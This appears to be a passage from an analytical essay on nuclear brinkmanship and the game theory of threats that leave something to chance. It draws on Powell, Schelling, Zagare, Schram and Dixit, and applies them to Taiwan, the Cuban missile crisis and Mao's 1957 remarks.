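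Real crises rarely involve a device that one side can't switch off. In Powell's models, both sides can quit at any time, and each chooses how far to let the danger rise before quitting. He compares this to an auction in which the bids are amounts of risk, an idea that goes back to his 1990 book on nuclear deterrence. If one state will hold on until the risk of disaster reaches 8 percent and the other until it reaches 3 percent, the second state quits at 3 percent and the first wins, unless disaster has already struck. Both states have run a 3 percent risk, but only the first has gained anything. A state that is sure to be outbid therefore shouldn't run any risk.

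When neither state knows the other's limit, both will usually quit well before reaching their own. Suppose a state with a critical risk of 10 percent (values again 100, 0 and −900) lets the danger rise by one more percentage point. This lowers its expected value by about 9 points, and it gains 100 if the other side quits in the meantime, so the step is worth taking only if the other side is at least 9 percent likely to quit. In one of Powell's examples, each state thinks the other's resolve is equally likely to be above or below 10 percent. A state whose resolve is exactly 10 percent then runs a risk of about 1.5 percent. For the cornered leader in the same position, the next step is worth taking even if his opponent has only about a 1 in 900 chance of quitting during it.

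As the adversary becomes more likely to be resolute, the threatener should quit earlier. Powell also finds that a state with a reputation for toughness will push harder, because it knows that its opponent expects to lose. The reputation needn't be accurate, so a moderately resolute state that everyone believes is fanatical can push further than a more resolute state that everyone believes is moderate.

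In an earlier paper, *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, Powell (1988) modelled a crisis as a sequence of bargaining moves between two states, each unsure of the other's resolve. He concluded that describing brinkmanship as a contest of resolve is misleading. The more resolute state may not prevail, and greater resolve can even lower a state's chance of prevailing and its expected payoff.

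That sounds like a mistake, but games in which players keep each other guessing can behave this way. Suppose one state must decide whether to take a step that carries a 10 percent risk of disaster, which it values at −400, and will concede if the step fails to move its opponent. If it values winning at 100 and conceding at 0, it is undecided when it thinks the opponent has a 44 percent chance of quitting. If the prize rises to 200, a 22 percent chance is enough to leave it undecided. In an equilibrium where the opponent quits just often enough to keep the state guessing, it will quit half as often against the state that wants the prize more. (This is a much simpler game than Powell's, and he may get the result by another route.)

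In the 2003 model, by contrast, extra resolve always makes a state hold on longer, and a reputation for resolve always helps it. Whether a risk-acceptant adversary has the advantage therefore depends partly on how the crisis unfolds, particularly on whether each side sets a limit for itself or responds to the other move by move. The rule that the side with the lower critical risk quits first holds exactly only when both sides know whose limit is lower, but then the crisis wouldn't start, so nobody would see the rule operate.

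### What happens as an adversary looks more like a rogue

In 2003 Powell used the auction to ask how American policy should treat a "rogue" state with a few nuclear weapons. He argued that such a state would be impossible to deter, as some officials had said, only if its leaders would rather suffer nuclear retaliation than back down, and he saw little evidence of that. He proposed defining a rogue as a state that is more determined to prevail than an ordinary state and so will run a greater risk.

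Powell's game has two decisions before any brinkmanship begins. The United States chooses whether to intervene against the smaller state, which then chooses whether to resist. If it resists, both sides start raising the risk. Powell then varies only how resolute the United States believes the smaller state to be. The more resolute it appears, the less likely the United States is to intervene and the more likely the smaller state is to resist an intervention. The smaller state's expected payoff rises and the American one falls.

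The chance that a confrontation ends in disaster is very low when the smaller state is probably irresolute, because everyone expects it to back down. The chance rises as the two sides become closer in apparent resolve, then falls again as it becomes clear that the smaller state is the more resolute, because the United States gives up. Anyone who judged the method by how seldom it ends in nuclear war would count that retreat as a success.

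Powell says his parameter values are only meant to be suggestive, so the rise and fall matters more than any particular percentage. He finds the same pattern with missile defences. A defence that stops some share of an attack reduces the cost of disaster to the United States by that share, so the United States behaves as if it were more resolute. For a state with the comfortable leader's values, a defence that worked half the time would raise its critical risk from 10 to 18 percent, and one that worked nine times in ten would raise it to 53 percent.

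In the model, missile defences make the United States more likely to intervene and its adversary less likely to resist, but the effect is slight until the defences are very good. If they strengthen American resolve without making it clearly superior, it becomes harder to tell which side is more resolute, and the probability of a nuclear attack on the United States rises. Against a rogue state, the defences must be extremely effective before that probability starts to fall. The risk can rise even though neither side misjudges anything, because the United States accepts more danger when it has a better chance of getting its way.

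### Adding soldiers to the gamble

These models leave out military power. States in Powell's auction influence each other only by enduring danger. Real governments also choose how many troops to send, and sending more may win the battle while making escalation more likely. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, adds this trade-off by letting the challenger decide how much military power to bring, knowing that more power means more risk.

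The model's main result is that the more likely the defender is to be the more resolute side, the less military power the challenger brings to bear. So a challenger facing a defender who will probably accept great danger may still act, but with a smaller force and more limited aims, while a challenger who is probably the more resolute side will bring more force. If escalation becomes more sensitive to the size of the force, the model predicts less conflict at high levels of violence and more at low levels, a pattern strategists call the stability-instability paradox. Making a confrontation more accident-prone may therefore lead an adversary to turn to smaller provocations rather than stop.

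*Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a challenger can win a limited military success and leave his opponent to choose between accepting the loss and escalating. To do this, he needs nuclear forces that would survive a first strike and a conventional operation that will succeed without crossing thresholds such as geographic boundaries or attacks on the opponent's nuclear submarines. Because the risky move is then the opponent's to make, the challenger doesn't need an especially high critical risk. Such operations are hard to carry out, though, and the opportunities should be rare. The method is also weaker against a risk-acceptant leader, because it depends on his judging that escalation is too dangerous.

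Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025) gives a reason why a government that relies on the risk of escalation may also need a bigger army. In his model, a defender chooses how strong a conventional force to build, a challenger decides whether to challenge, and the defender either gives in or fights. A war can end in victory for either side or in an accidental nuclear exchange. Evenly matched armies fight longer wars, which allow more chances for a false alarm, a misread map or an attack on the wrong command post. The nuclear danger is therefore greatest when the armies are equal and smallest when one is far stronger.

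The danger of escalation makes war worse for the challenger, so the defender may be able to deter him with a smaller army. But it also makes war worse for the defender, and if he is no longer willing to fight, he needs a larger army to make his threat believable.

Schram's formulas, with some invented numbers, can give a war a 20 percent chance of turning nuclear when the sides are equal and an 8 percent chance when the defender has a 90 percent chance of winning. Suppose the defender values the disputed territory at 100 and a nuclear exchange at −900, and ignore the costs of conventional fighting. Without nuclear weapons, he would fight at any odds. With them, fighting an equal opponent is worth −140 to him, so he would rather give in. He becomes willing to fight only when his chance of winning reaches about 90 percent.

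If the challenger has the same values, he will stay away from a defender that strong. But a challenger who values nuclear disaster at −11 still expects to gain about 8 points from a war he has one chance in ten of winning, unless he would lose more than that in the conventional fighting. The shared risk has forced the defender to build a large army but has barely affected the challenger. Schram doesn't discuss leaders of this kind, but his model shows this effect on a defender who relies on chance.

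Schram uses the model to explain why NATO and the Warsaw Pact spent so much on conventional forces, and why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 with such force. A quick, overwhelming operation leaves less time for accidents, so the fear of escalation can make a government more aggressive. He contrasts this with Powell's 2015 model, which generally predicts restraint. The Hungarian case fits Schram's theory, but one episode can't show that Soviet leaders were thinking about accidental nuclear war. His result also depends on the assumption that closely matched armies fight longer, for which he cites supporting studies and one exception. If that assumption holds, a challenger who expects to win within days has little to fear from a danger that builds up over weeks, whatever his attitude to risk.

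### Zagare's objection

Frank Zagare, a political scientist, thinks the theory went wrong at the start. In *Double deterrence* (2023), he complains that classical deterrence theory treats leaders as rational when someone is deterring them and irrational when they are deterring others. He includes Schelling in this, quoting Schelling's remark that it doesn't always help to be fully rational. The complaint is fair against a threat to choose mutual destruction. It is much weaker against a threat that leaves disaster to chance, since a player who relies on one never has to choose disaster, and Powell's players calculate their own advantage throughout.

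Zagare's alternative, developed with the mathematician Marc Kilgour, is perfect deterrence theory, which assumes that players are always rational. In this theory, a threat is credible if the threatener prefers conflict to losing, so that carrying it out would make sense. It is capable if the adversary prefers the status quo to conflict, so that carrying it out would hurt him. The theory also holds that no one can deter a dissatisfied state without a capable threat.

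Capability separates catastrophe-seeking leaders from those who merely accept high risk. When the demand is only that an adversary leave things as they are, giving way means accepting the status quo. A catastrophe-seeking leader prefers disaster to the status quo, so a threat of disaster isn't capable against him. It is capable against everyone else, however high their critical risk. But such a threat is hard to make credible, since hardly any government prefers nuclear war to a limited loss, and Zagare's game has no element of chance to solve this problem. His theory therefore gives less reason than Schelling's to expect nuclear threats over modest stakes to work, but more reason to expect deterrence to work where a defender would rather fight a limited war than concede.

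It also separates two moments that the critical risk tends to combine. Zagare describes a "Determined" challenger who would rather fight than back down once the defender has defied him, so no ordinary threat of conflict will move him then. But he prefers the status quo to war, so he won't make his demand if he knows the defender will fight. Some leaders who look immune to threats in the middle of a crisis might have been deterred before it began, when they would have had to give up only an ambition.

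The two schools agree that uncertainty is important. Kilgour and Zagare (2007), in *Explaining Limited Conflicts*, analysed a game in which a challenger may start a conflict and each side may then concede or escalate. Limited conflicts didn't occur when both sides had complete information, much as Powell finds no crises when both know who is more resolute. Zagare's essay states that "Risk taking leaders are the most dangerous", but he does not develop the remark. His categories suggest that a leader's order of preferences matters more than his taste for risk.

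### The case for relying on chance over Taiwan

Taiwan is the hardest current test for all these arguments, because China probably cares more about the island than the United States does. Kristofer Seibt, a US Army strategist, argues in an essay published by the Army War College that a threat that leaves something to chance could still deter a Chinese attack. An American promise to defend Taiwan may not be believable, because China's military power is growing, its determination to take the island seems to be hardening, and American willingness to fight is in doubt. But for the threat to work, Beijing only has to fear that a war would draw in the United States anyway.

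Seibt describes several ways this could happen. The United States might feel compelled to intervene to reassure its other allies, and the fighting could then threaten Japan and South Korea and draw them in. A clash between American and Chinese forces could turn nuclear through miscalculation or the pressure of events. He argues that a nuclear exchange would cause such great losses that even a low probability of one might deter Beijing. He also cites the economic damage to China, which depends on exports, and the danger that a costly war would turn the Chinese public against the Communist Party.

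This is the best case for the method because it doesn't require Washington to be the more resolute side. Given the comfortable leader's values, an 11 percent chance of catastrophe would deter Beijing even if it were sure that the Americans would rather not fight. The threat would work because any invasion would carry a danger of accidents that Beijing couldn't rule out after starting the war. An American president wouldn't have to create that danger and then sustain it against a more determined opponent.

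Seibt acknowledges that the threat deters only if China's leaders see uncontrolled escalation as both real and intolerably dangerous. It weakens if they are less afraid of a wider war, or more confident that they can control it and win quickly. He calls the strategy "deeply unsatisfying and ultimately unsustainable". He also notes other analysts' argument that a risk-acceptant China might use the same method against the United States, for example by threatening to strike the American homeland so that Washington backs down. He offers no evidence of how Chinese leaders judge the odds.

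His case also mixes two kinds of uncertainty with opposite effects. Uncertainty about events, such as whether a naval clash would spread, adds to the danger that Beijing must weigh. Uncertainty about which side is more resolute gives each government a reason to think the other will back down, and in Powell's models this starts crises and makes them dangerous. American ambiguity over Taiwan could produce both. The economic damage is different because severe disruption to trade would be an almost certain cost of war, which even a leader who didn't mind gambling would have to bear.

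A quick victory is a more immediate problem. In 2021 Elbridge Colby, now a senior Pentagon official, warned that China could use its local superiority to seize Taiwan and make the result seem too difficult, costly and risky for the island's partners to reverse. Beijing would already have taken the risks of the first few days, and Washington would have to decide whether to start the next round of fighting. This plan depends more on Beijing's confidence in its navy than on a fondness for risk.

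### Where the force runs out

The critical risk shows whether a leader will accept a particular demand. A change in the worst settlement he would take shows whether a threat has affected him at all. He will accept any terms worth at least as much to him as standing firm, which at a risk r is worth (1 − r)W + rD, as before. If standing firm would otherwise be sure to succeed, he wouldn't settle for less than W without the threat. The threat therefore lowers the value of the worst settlement he would take by r(W − D).

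Here are five leaders facing an 11 percent risk of disaster. Each would insist on terms worth 100 if there were no danger.

| Leader | Winning | What the threatener demands | Disaster | Worst terms he accepts at 11 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable | 100 | 0 | −900 | −10 |
| Cornered | 100 | −800 | −900 | −10 |
| Thinks disaster little worse than losing | 100 | 0 | −11 | 88 |
| Prefers disaster to giving way | 100 | 0 | 50 | 94.5 |
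| Prefers disaster even to winning | 100 | 0 | 150 | 105.5 |

The threat has moved both leaders by the same amount, though the comfortable one accepts the demand and the cornered one refuses it. (Each leader values settlements for himself, so terms worth −10 to one needn't be worth −10 to the other.) The threat has kept its force against the cornered leader, but the threatener has asked for too much and would do better with a demand that leader could survive.

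The third leader has the same critical risk as the cornered one, about 90 percent. But an 11 percent risk hardly affects him, and he would have to get most of what he wants to settle. The threat does lose force against him, because he has little to fear from the disaster.

The threat loses all its force for a given demand when the adversary prefers disaster to meeting that demand. The fourth leader is in this position, although a high enough risk could still push him into a compromise worth more than 50. The fifth leader is the only one for whom the threat makes defiance more attractive.

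The threat also has no force when both sides know that the adversary will hold out longer and the threatener is free to stop, since the adversary can then expect the danger to end without his giving in. It also fails if the adversary doesn't believe in the danger or expects to escape it by winning quickly. If the threatener is only fairly sure that the adversary has the higher limit, the threat still has some chance of working, and that chance falls as the threatener's doubts disappear. The threatener's own limit determines how much risk he can use. An 11 percent risk would bring the comfortable leader to terms, but a threatener with the same values would call it off at 10 percent if he could.

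## When does raising the shared risk backfire?

A threat fails when the adversary doesn't give way, and it backfires when the threatener ends up worse off than if he had kept quiet. Suppose a government that was going to concede an island anyway first threatens to recall its ambassador, and the other side doesn't give way. The threat has failed, but the government has lost almost nothing. If it had put its forces on alert before conceding, it would have run a risk of war and still lost the island.

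A threat can also do harm even when it succeeds. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance*, Barash argues that the devices strategists invent to make nuclear threats believable may work and still leave all sides less secure. Smaller nuclear weapons make a threat more believable because a leader might use them, but that possibility also makes them dangerous. In Powell's model, all but the best missile defences also win concessions while raising the danger.

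Unless a leader wants disaster for its own sake, a threat can backfire only if it does something besides raise the shared risk. A leader who accepts danger does so only for the sake of what he might win. The cornered leader, who will accept up to a 90 percent risk of disaster, would still rather stand firm at 5 percent than at 20. The same is true of a leader who loves gambling, because each extra percentage point of danger turns a point of his chance of winning into a chance of the outcome he likes least.

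### The cautious leave first

When a state raises the danger step by step, the adversaries who fear disaster most give way early, so the longer a crisis lasts, the more likely it is that the opponent will never give way.

Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, model the Cuban missile crisis as thirteen steps, one for each day. On any day either side may concede. If neither does, disaster strikes with a probability that rises daily and that neither side controls. Winning is worth 1 to each side and losing costs 1. Disaster costs each side an amount that the other doesn't know and that is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 10. Each side therefore has a one-in-ten chance of being catastrophe-seeking, meaning that it prefers disaster to losing and so never concedes.

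By the last two days, only leaders who rate the harm from disaster below 1.8 are still holding out. More than half of them rate it below 1, compared with a tenth of the leaders at the start. The chance that the other side will concede drops sharply just as the daily danger becomes severe. The chance of disaster over the whole crisis is nearly 60 percent.

Dixit and colleagues call their inputs guesses. They start the daily risk at 1 percent, use President Kennedy's estimate of 20 percent or more for the middle of the crisis, and make disaster certain on the last day. They report broadly similar results when the worst possible cost of disaster is 5 or 20 instead of 10, so the sorting doesn't depend on that number. They suggest both sides may also have lasted so long because each underestimated the danger until the near-collisions of the final two days. Leaders who underestimate the danger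 also survive the sorting, so the opponents left late in a crisis may include them as well as leaders who can't be frightened.

The leaders who never concede were there from the beginning, so sorting doesn't make anyone more dangerous. The threatener also gains a concession from everyone who leaves early. He ends up worse off only if he keeps raising the danger after the easy concessions stop, which his earlier successes may encourage him to do. Suppose ninety of a hundred adversaries will yield when the danger reaches 10 percent and the other ten will never yield. A threatener who raises it to 10 percent wins ninety times. If he concludes that threats work nine times in ten and tries a bigger one on the remaining ten, he will win none of them.

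Dixit and colleagues advise starting small, raising the risk gradually, and revising one's estimate of the opponent each time he refuses to back down. They think that in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis each side at first badly underestimated the other's toughness and corrected the mistake almost too late.

### The adversary can pull the same lever

A shared danger also puts pressure on the side that created it. Dixit and colleagues point out that Kennedy was in effect telling the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that only Khrushchev could stop the slide toward war, while Khrushchev was in effect telling Kennedy that only Kennedy could. Schelling had seen that an aggressor could use the method too, by designing his advance so that even local resistance looks likely to escalate, which makes resisting less attractive. He suggested that some Soviet mischief might be an attempt to intimidate in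 this way.

Suppose a threatener whose critical risk is 10 percent puts his forces on alert and creates an 8 percent danger. His adversary responds by sending up his own bombers, which adds another 4 percent. The total is now about 12 percent, so the threatener gives way. He created two-thirds of the danger that made him back down. If he had done nothing, the adversary would have had to create all of it and would have looked like the aggressor.

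The threatener's allies may give way before he does, because they often live closer to the danger. Barash recalls that when NATO was relying on battlefield nuclear weapons to deter the Red Army, one of its generals complained that "German towns are only two kilotons apart". Carrying out the threat that protected West Germany would have destroyed much of it. An adversary who can't frighten the threatener may therefore do better to frighten the allies.

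But frightened people don't always become more accommodating. Chubb (2024), in *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, surveyed 799 international affairs experts, many of them in countries near China, about a hypothetical crisis between China and their own country. They gave their views before and after Beijing went public by issuing a threat, leading a wave of online outrage and permitting street demonstrations. Afterwards the experts thought China was much more likely to use force and less likely to back down, but the effect on the policies they favoured generally ran against Beijing's interests. Experts answering a questionnaire may not react as leaders would in a real crisis, but their answers suggest that raising the risk can also backfire on an adversary who tries to turn it against the other side.

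The war in Ukraine points the same way. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), a debate about Pauly and McDermott's article of the same name, Janice Gross Stein notes that Washington neither answered Vladimir Putin's nuclear threats in kind nor gave in to them. It warned that if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon, the response would be severe but conventional. Joshua Rovner raises the possibility that such threats have no effect, neither winning concessions nor causing escalation. Pauly and McDermott reply that the net effect is still unclear. That seems fair, both for claims that such threats backfire and for claims that they work.

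### Dares and dangers

In *Arms and Influence* Schelling compares brinkmanship to chicken, in which two drivers head for a collision and the first to swerve loses. Most games need two willing players, but with chicken, he writes, "it takes two not to play", because anyone who declines a public invitation has already lost. The players are usually fighting over what everyone will expect of them in future, and the road itself may hardly matter. A driver who swerves every time becomes known for it, so if he finally decides not to, the other driver won't be expecting it and they will crash.

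A public threat can therefore backfire. Suppose the comfortable leader, whose limit is 10 percent, is about to give way to an 11 percent danger. If the threatener has made the demand publicly, giving way also means humiliation. If that humiliation is a fifth as bad for the leader as winning is good, his limit rises to 12 percent and he stands firm. The threatener could raise the risk to 13 percent, but doing that publicly may push the limit up again. The threatener's own reputation is also at stake, which makes it harder for him to stop.

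Anger, like humiliation, can make it harder for an adversary to yield, and anger is hard to predict. Pauly and McDermott, in their contribution to Hymans and colleagues, argue that Putin may not know in advance where his red lines are or what he will do if someone crosses them. If so, someone threatening him can't know beforehand whether a given threat will have this effect.

Some experimental evidence suggests that threats harden the public. For *Can China Back Down*, Quek and Johnston (2018) ran a survey experiment in China about a hypothetical conflict with Japan to test what would let a Chinese leader make concessions without enraging people at home. Their results suggest that he could calm the public by promising economic sanctions instead of force, accepting United Nations mediation, appealing to China's peaceful identity, or citing the economic costs of war. American military threats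 may instead make the public more hostile and de-escalation harder. Quek and Johnston also cite evidence that Chinese leaders may want more flexibility in a crisis. If so, an American threat could take away room to retreat that Beijing wanted. The experiment measured the public's reactions, not the leaders', so its importance depends on how much the leaders fear the public.

Schelling also thought that people find it easier to retreat from an impersonal risk than from an opponent. A government that recalls its ships because the sea has become dangerous hasn't obeyed anybody. The Chinese experiment fits this too, since the reasons that seemed to make retreat easier were ones a leader could present as his own without losing face, such as the cost of a war.

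But leaders may also find it easier to stay in a danger that none of them feels responsible for. In his introduction to the round table, Jacques Hymans recalls the historian Marc Trachtenberg's account of July 1914. Trachtenberg argued that the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, gave up trying to control events rather than losing control of them. Other scholars dispute this, but Trachtenberg's worry applies to any method that relies on chance. Talk of forces beyond anyone's control comforts politicians who want to avoid responsibility for what happens. A leader who would never choose a war might accept a 20 percent chance of one because he never has to choose the war itself.

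Schelling's two observations are compatible, because even when a danger is impersonal, the demand attached to it can be a public dare, and an adversary who retreats will then look as if he has obeyed. What matters is whether he can give way without seeming to. Schelling thought a country's reputation was worth some sacrifice and risk, but he warned against staking it on something unworthy, and he thought it just as important to help the adversary separate his prestige from the dispute. The threatener may need the same help. In 1962 Kennedy offered to remove American missiles from Turkey after a few months, on condition that the Soviets never mentioned it in public.

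Raising the shared risk also backfires when giving way wouldn't end the danger. Dixit and colleagues insist that a threatener must be able to reverse course quickly once the adversary complies. Curtis LeMay, the American air force chief, wanted to attack Cuba even after Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw his missiles. If the Soviets had feared that Kennedy couldn't restrain officers like LeMay, they would have had nothing to gain by withdrawing. A threatener who displays his loss of control too convincingly can persuade his adversary that giving way won't make them any safer.

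### Giving a catastrophe-seeker his catastrophe

Some adversaries would welcome a shared risk of disaster, but a leader who prefers disaster to defeat may not. If he expects to win, he would rather the threatener hadn't created the risk, because a disaster could deprive him of victory.

Now suppose the opponent is losing and values defeat at 0 and disaster at 50. A 20 percent chance of disaster is then worth 10 to him, so the threatener has improved the opponent's position. An opponent who prefers shared disaster to defeat gains most from a shared danger when he is losing. Schelling thought that deliberately raising the risk of general war might suit the side in danger of losing a limited one. A side that is already winning has less to gain from raising the risk, and it has much to lose against this kind of opponent.

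A leader who prefers disaster even to victory is riskier to threaten this way, because he will try to increase the danger. The threatener may have planned a 20 percent risk, but this adversary can fire on a patrol plane or jam a radar until an accident happens.

Nobody knows how common either type is. Schelling allowed for "a few deviants" who would prefer the punishment to complying, and the 10 percent that Dixit and colleagues assume is a guess. But whether a threat is worth making can depend on whether the real figure is 2 percent or 10 percent.

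### When is the threat still worth making?

Suppose a threatener must either yield, which costs him L, or create a risk r of a disaster that would cost him D. An ordinary adversary backs down at once, so the threat costs nothing. A risk-acceptant adversary holds out to the end. The threatener then suffers disaster with probability r, and otherwise yields after all. His expected cost against that adversary is rD + (1 − r)L. If q is the chance that he faces such an adversary, the threat pays when q(rD + (1 − r)L) is less than L, so q must be below

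L/(rD + (1 − r)L)

With L = 100 and r = 0.2, if disaster means a loss of 1,000, the threat is worth making when the chance of facing a risk-acceptant adversary, who won't back down, is below 36 percent. If disaster means a loss of 10,000, that chance must be below 5 percent.

Schelling derived the same condition slightly differently. He set the gain from a successful threat at 1 and the harm from carrying it out at Y, and found that the chance of failure must be below 1/(1 + rY). The formulas match if L is 1 and D is 1 + Y. He compared the problem to deterring burglars. A high enough chance of prison will stop those who steal for money, but no legal threat will stop those who steal for fun.

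He also showed that the risk must exceed the ordinary adversary's critical risk, or nobody will back down, and stay below a ceiling that falls as disaster becomes worse for the threatener. If a quarter of adversaries are risk-acceptant and the threatener would lose 100 by yielding, the ceiling is 33 percent when it would lose 1,000 in a disaster and 3 percent when it would lose 10,000. If ordinary adversaries give way only above 10 percent, the first threatener can choose a risk between 10 and 33 percent, but no level of risk works for the second.

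If there are only two kinds of adversary, the best threat is the smallest one that persuades the ordinary kind, because any extra risk only makes encounters with the kind that welcomes risk more dangerous. Schelling noted that this changes if adversaries vary by degree. Each increase in risk then persuades a few more of them, so a larger threat may be worth the danger.

The calculation is only an illustration, and its assumptions mostly favour making the threat. The table shows the effect of changing them one at a time. Each figure is the highest chance of facing a risk-acceptant adversary at which the threat is still worth making.

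| Assumption | Disaster costs 1,000 | Disaster costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent risk, as above | 36% | 5% |
| 11 percent risk, which still moves the ordinary adversary | 50% | 8% |
| Yielding after a failed threat costs 200 instead of 100 | 28% | 5% |
| 2 percent chance of disaster before the ordinary adversary can comply | 31% | The threat never pays |
| A public dare makes one in five ordinary adversaries hold out | 20% | The threat never pays |
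| The adversary who holds out can make disaster certain | 10% | 1% |

When disaster is bad enough, even a small fault in the threat makes it worse than yielding. For example, if disaster means a loss of 10,000, a 2 percent chance that something goes wrong before the adversary can comply adds an average loss of 200, twice the loss from yielding at the start. Schelling's example of this problem is a gun that goes off before the burglar can obey.

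The formula also assumes that the threatener can't switch the danger off. A 20 percent risk is above his own critical risk, which is 10 percent if disaster would be a loss of 1,000 to him, so he would want to stop as soon as he learned that the adversary was holding out. An adversary who knew that the threatener could stop would wait. An ordinary adversary might also speed up or hide the activity he has been told to stop, rather than yield or stand firm, as a state might with an AI project that a rival threatens to sabotage.

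If Dixit and colleagues are right that about one leader in ten will never concede, creating a 20 percent risk of disaster is worthwhile for a threatener who thinks disaster is ten times worse than yielding, but not for one who thinks it is a hundred times worse. By the last two days of the crisis they study, more than half of the remaining opponents are leaders who will never concede. The first threatener was right to begin, but would then be wrong to create another 20 percent risk.

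## What do nuclear crises and experiments show about risk-takers?

There is little direct evidence about how leaders respond to a shared risk of nuclear war. No crisis between nuclear-armed states has ended in a nuclear attack, and leaders rarely write down how much danger they think they are in. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the best exception, because two allied leaders faced the same danger on the same weekend, drew opposite conclusions, and then argued about it by letter.

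### Khrushchev and Castro

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba, where Fidel Castro's revolutionary government expected an American invasion. President Kennedy announced the discovery on 22 October, ordered a naval blockade and demanded the missiles' removal. In a letter to Kennedy four days later, translated in *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), Khrushchev compared the crisis to a rope with the knot of war tied in it. The harder the two leaders pulled, the tighter the knot would become, until even the man who had tied it couldn't undo it.

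On 27 October an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and a missile brought down another over Cuba, killing its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Neither leader had ordered either event. Center for Free Cuba's *Castro sends letter to Khrushchev requesting nuclear first strike on USA* (2022) recounts that Castro had told his gunners that morning to start firing on American reconnaissance aircraft. But Soviet officers on the island launched the missile that hit Anderson's plane, without asking Moscow. Khrushchev seems not to have known this. He reproached Castro for the shootdown the next day, and Castro's answer, *Letter from Fidel Castro to Khrushchev* (1962), repeats the complaint: "Yesterday you shot down one such plane". Castro didn't correct him. He replied that the flights had become a real danger and defended his anti-aircraft measures.

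American sailors dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. An officer on board the submarine later said that the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, but others calmed him down. Some people who have studied the episode do not accept the officer's account.

A danger can deter only someone who knows about it. Kennedy didn't know about the torpedo, or that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons, so neither could have made him more cautious. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells a similar case from September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an incoming American strike. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, put the warning down to computer error and didn't pass it up the chain of command, so it couldn't have frightened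 his leaders.

On the evening of 27 October, Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev, offering to end the blockade and promise publicly not to invade Cuba if the Soviets removed the missiles. In the letter, which Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) reproduces, he warned that there would be "a grave risk to the peace of the world" if the crisis went on. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal the next day.

The incidents of 27 October probably hurried Khrushchev toward a bargain that he already wanted. Notes of the Soviet leadership's meetings, published decades later, suggest that by 25 October he was willing to trade the missiles for a promise not to invade Cuba. The United States also had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union and overwhelming conventional forces around Cuba, and getting something in return made it less painful for him to give way. Nobody can say how much of the outcome each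 factor explains.

As the danger grew in the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev both tried to keep control, as Sechser and Fuhrmann would expect, and neither behaved much like Schelling's man rocking the boat. Moscow told its commanders in Cuba not to use nuclear weapons without its order, and Kennedy chose not to bomb the battery that had shot down Anderson's U-2.

Castro reacted very differently. On the night of 26 October, he drafted a letter to Khrushchev at the Soviet embassy in Havana with help from the ambassador, Aleksander Alekseev. *Dark Beyond Darkness* (Blight and Lang, 2018) reconstructs their conversation. Alekseev asks whether Castro means that the Soviet Union should launch a nuclear strike first, and Castro says that under certain circumstances it should forestall the Americans.

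*Fidel Castro's Letter* is more qualified than its reputation suggests. Castro expected an American attack within 24 to 72 hours and thought air strikes on particular targets more likely than an invasion. But if the Americans did invade to occupy Cuba, he wrote, the Soviet Union must never let them strike first with nuclear weapons, and "that would be the moment to eliminate this danger forever". Some summaries call this a retaliatory strike, while Khrushchev took it as a proposal for a first strike. Both are defensible, since the strike would have been a response to an invasion but also the first use of nuclear weapons.

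Khrushchev replied on 30 October that such a strike would have started a thermonuclear world war in which Cuba would have burned and the Soviet Union and its allies would have suffered terribly. He said he understood Castro's motives but thought the proposal wrong, because people didn't fight imperialism in order to die. He was blunter that day with the Czechoslovak leader Antonín Novotný, telling him that the letter had appalled him and that Castro had no idea what thermonuclear war was, according to a summary of their conversation in the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60*.

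Castro disputed the last point. On 31 October he wrote back that he had not proposed attacking in the middle of the crisis, only after an invasion, and that Cubans had known a nuclear war would annihilate them. They still hadn't asked Khrushchev to take the missiles away. At a conference in Havana in 1992 he told Robert McNamara, Kennedy's former defence secretary, that he would have agreed to the use of nuclear weapons if the Americans had invaded.

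If Castro meant this, he preferred disaster to accepting American occupation, which makes him catastrophe-seeking for that demand but not necessarily for others. The letter also rests on a forecast, like the decision to strike first in Ellsberg's analysis of surprise attack. Castro argued that an invasion would make an American first strike too likely to wait for, so he may have given this advice because he believed nuclear war was about to happen anyway. In 2010, when the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg asked whether his advice still seemed logical, Castro said that after what he had seen, and knowing what he now knew, it hadn't been worth it. He may have corrected his estimate, had a change of heart, or been speaking with hindsight in old age.

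The same danger therefore deterred Khrushchev but not Castro, and the crisis ended peacefully partly because Khrushchev controlled the missiles. Castro's boldness also frightened Khrushchev more than it frightened Washington, which didn't know about Castro's letter. The settlement did more for Castro than any threat could have. Khrushchev wrote to him on 28 October that it protected Cuba from invasion and war (*Letter from Khrushchev to Fidel Castro*, 1962). Castro was furious that nobody had consulted him, but he no longer faced the outcome he had called worse than nuclear war.

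### Mao's arithmetic

In November 1957 Mao Zedong told a meeting of communist leaders in Moscow that a nuclear war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, or perhaps half. He said the other half would survive, imperialism would be gone, the whole world would become socialist, and in time the population would recover. According to Khrushchev's memoirs, the Czechoslovak leader Antonín Novotný objected that his country had only twelve million people and would lose all of them.

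Taken literally, Mao was describing a disaster not much worse than losing, and perhaps better. A leader who believed this would be very hard to frighten, but Mao's conduct the next year looked more cautious. In August 1958 his artillery began shelling Quemoy, an island just off the Chinese coast that his Nationalist rivals in Taiwan held with American backing. The United States sent a large fleet and began escorting supply ships. Mao ordered his gunners not to fire on American vessels, his government offered to resume talks with Washington, and in October he cut the shelling to alternate days. He admitted to colleagues that he hadn't expected it to cause such an uproar.

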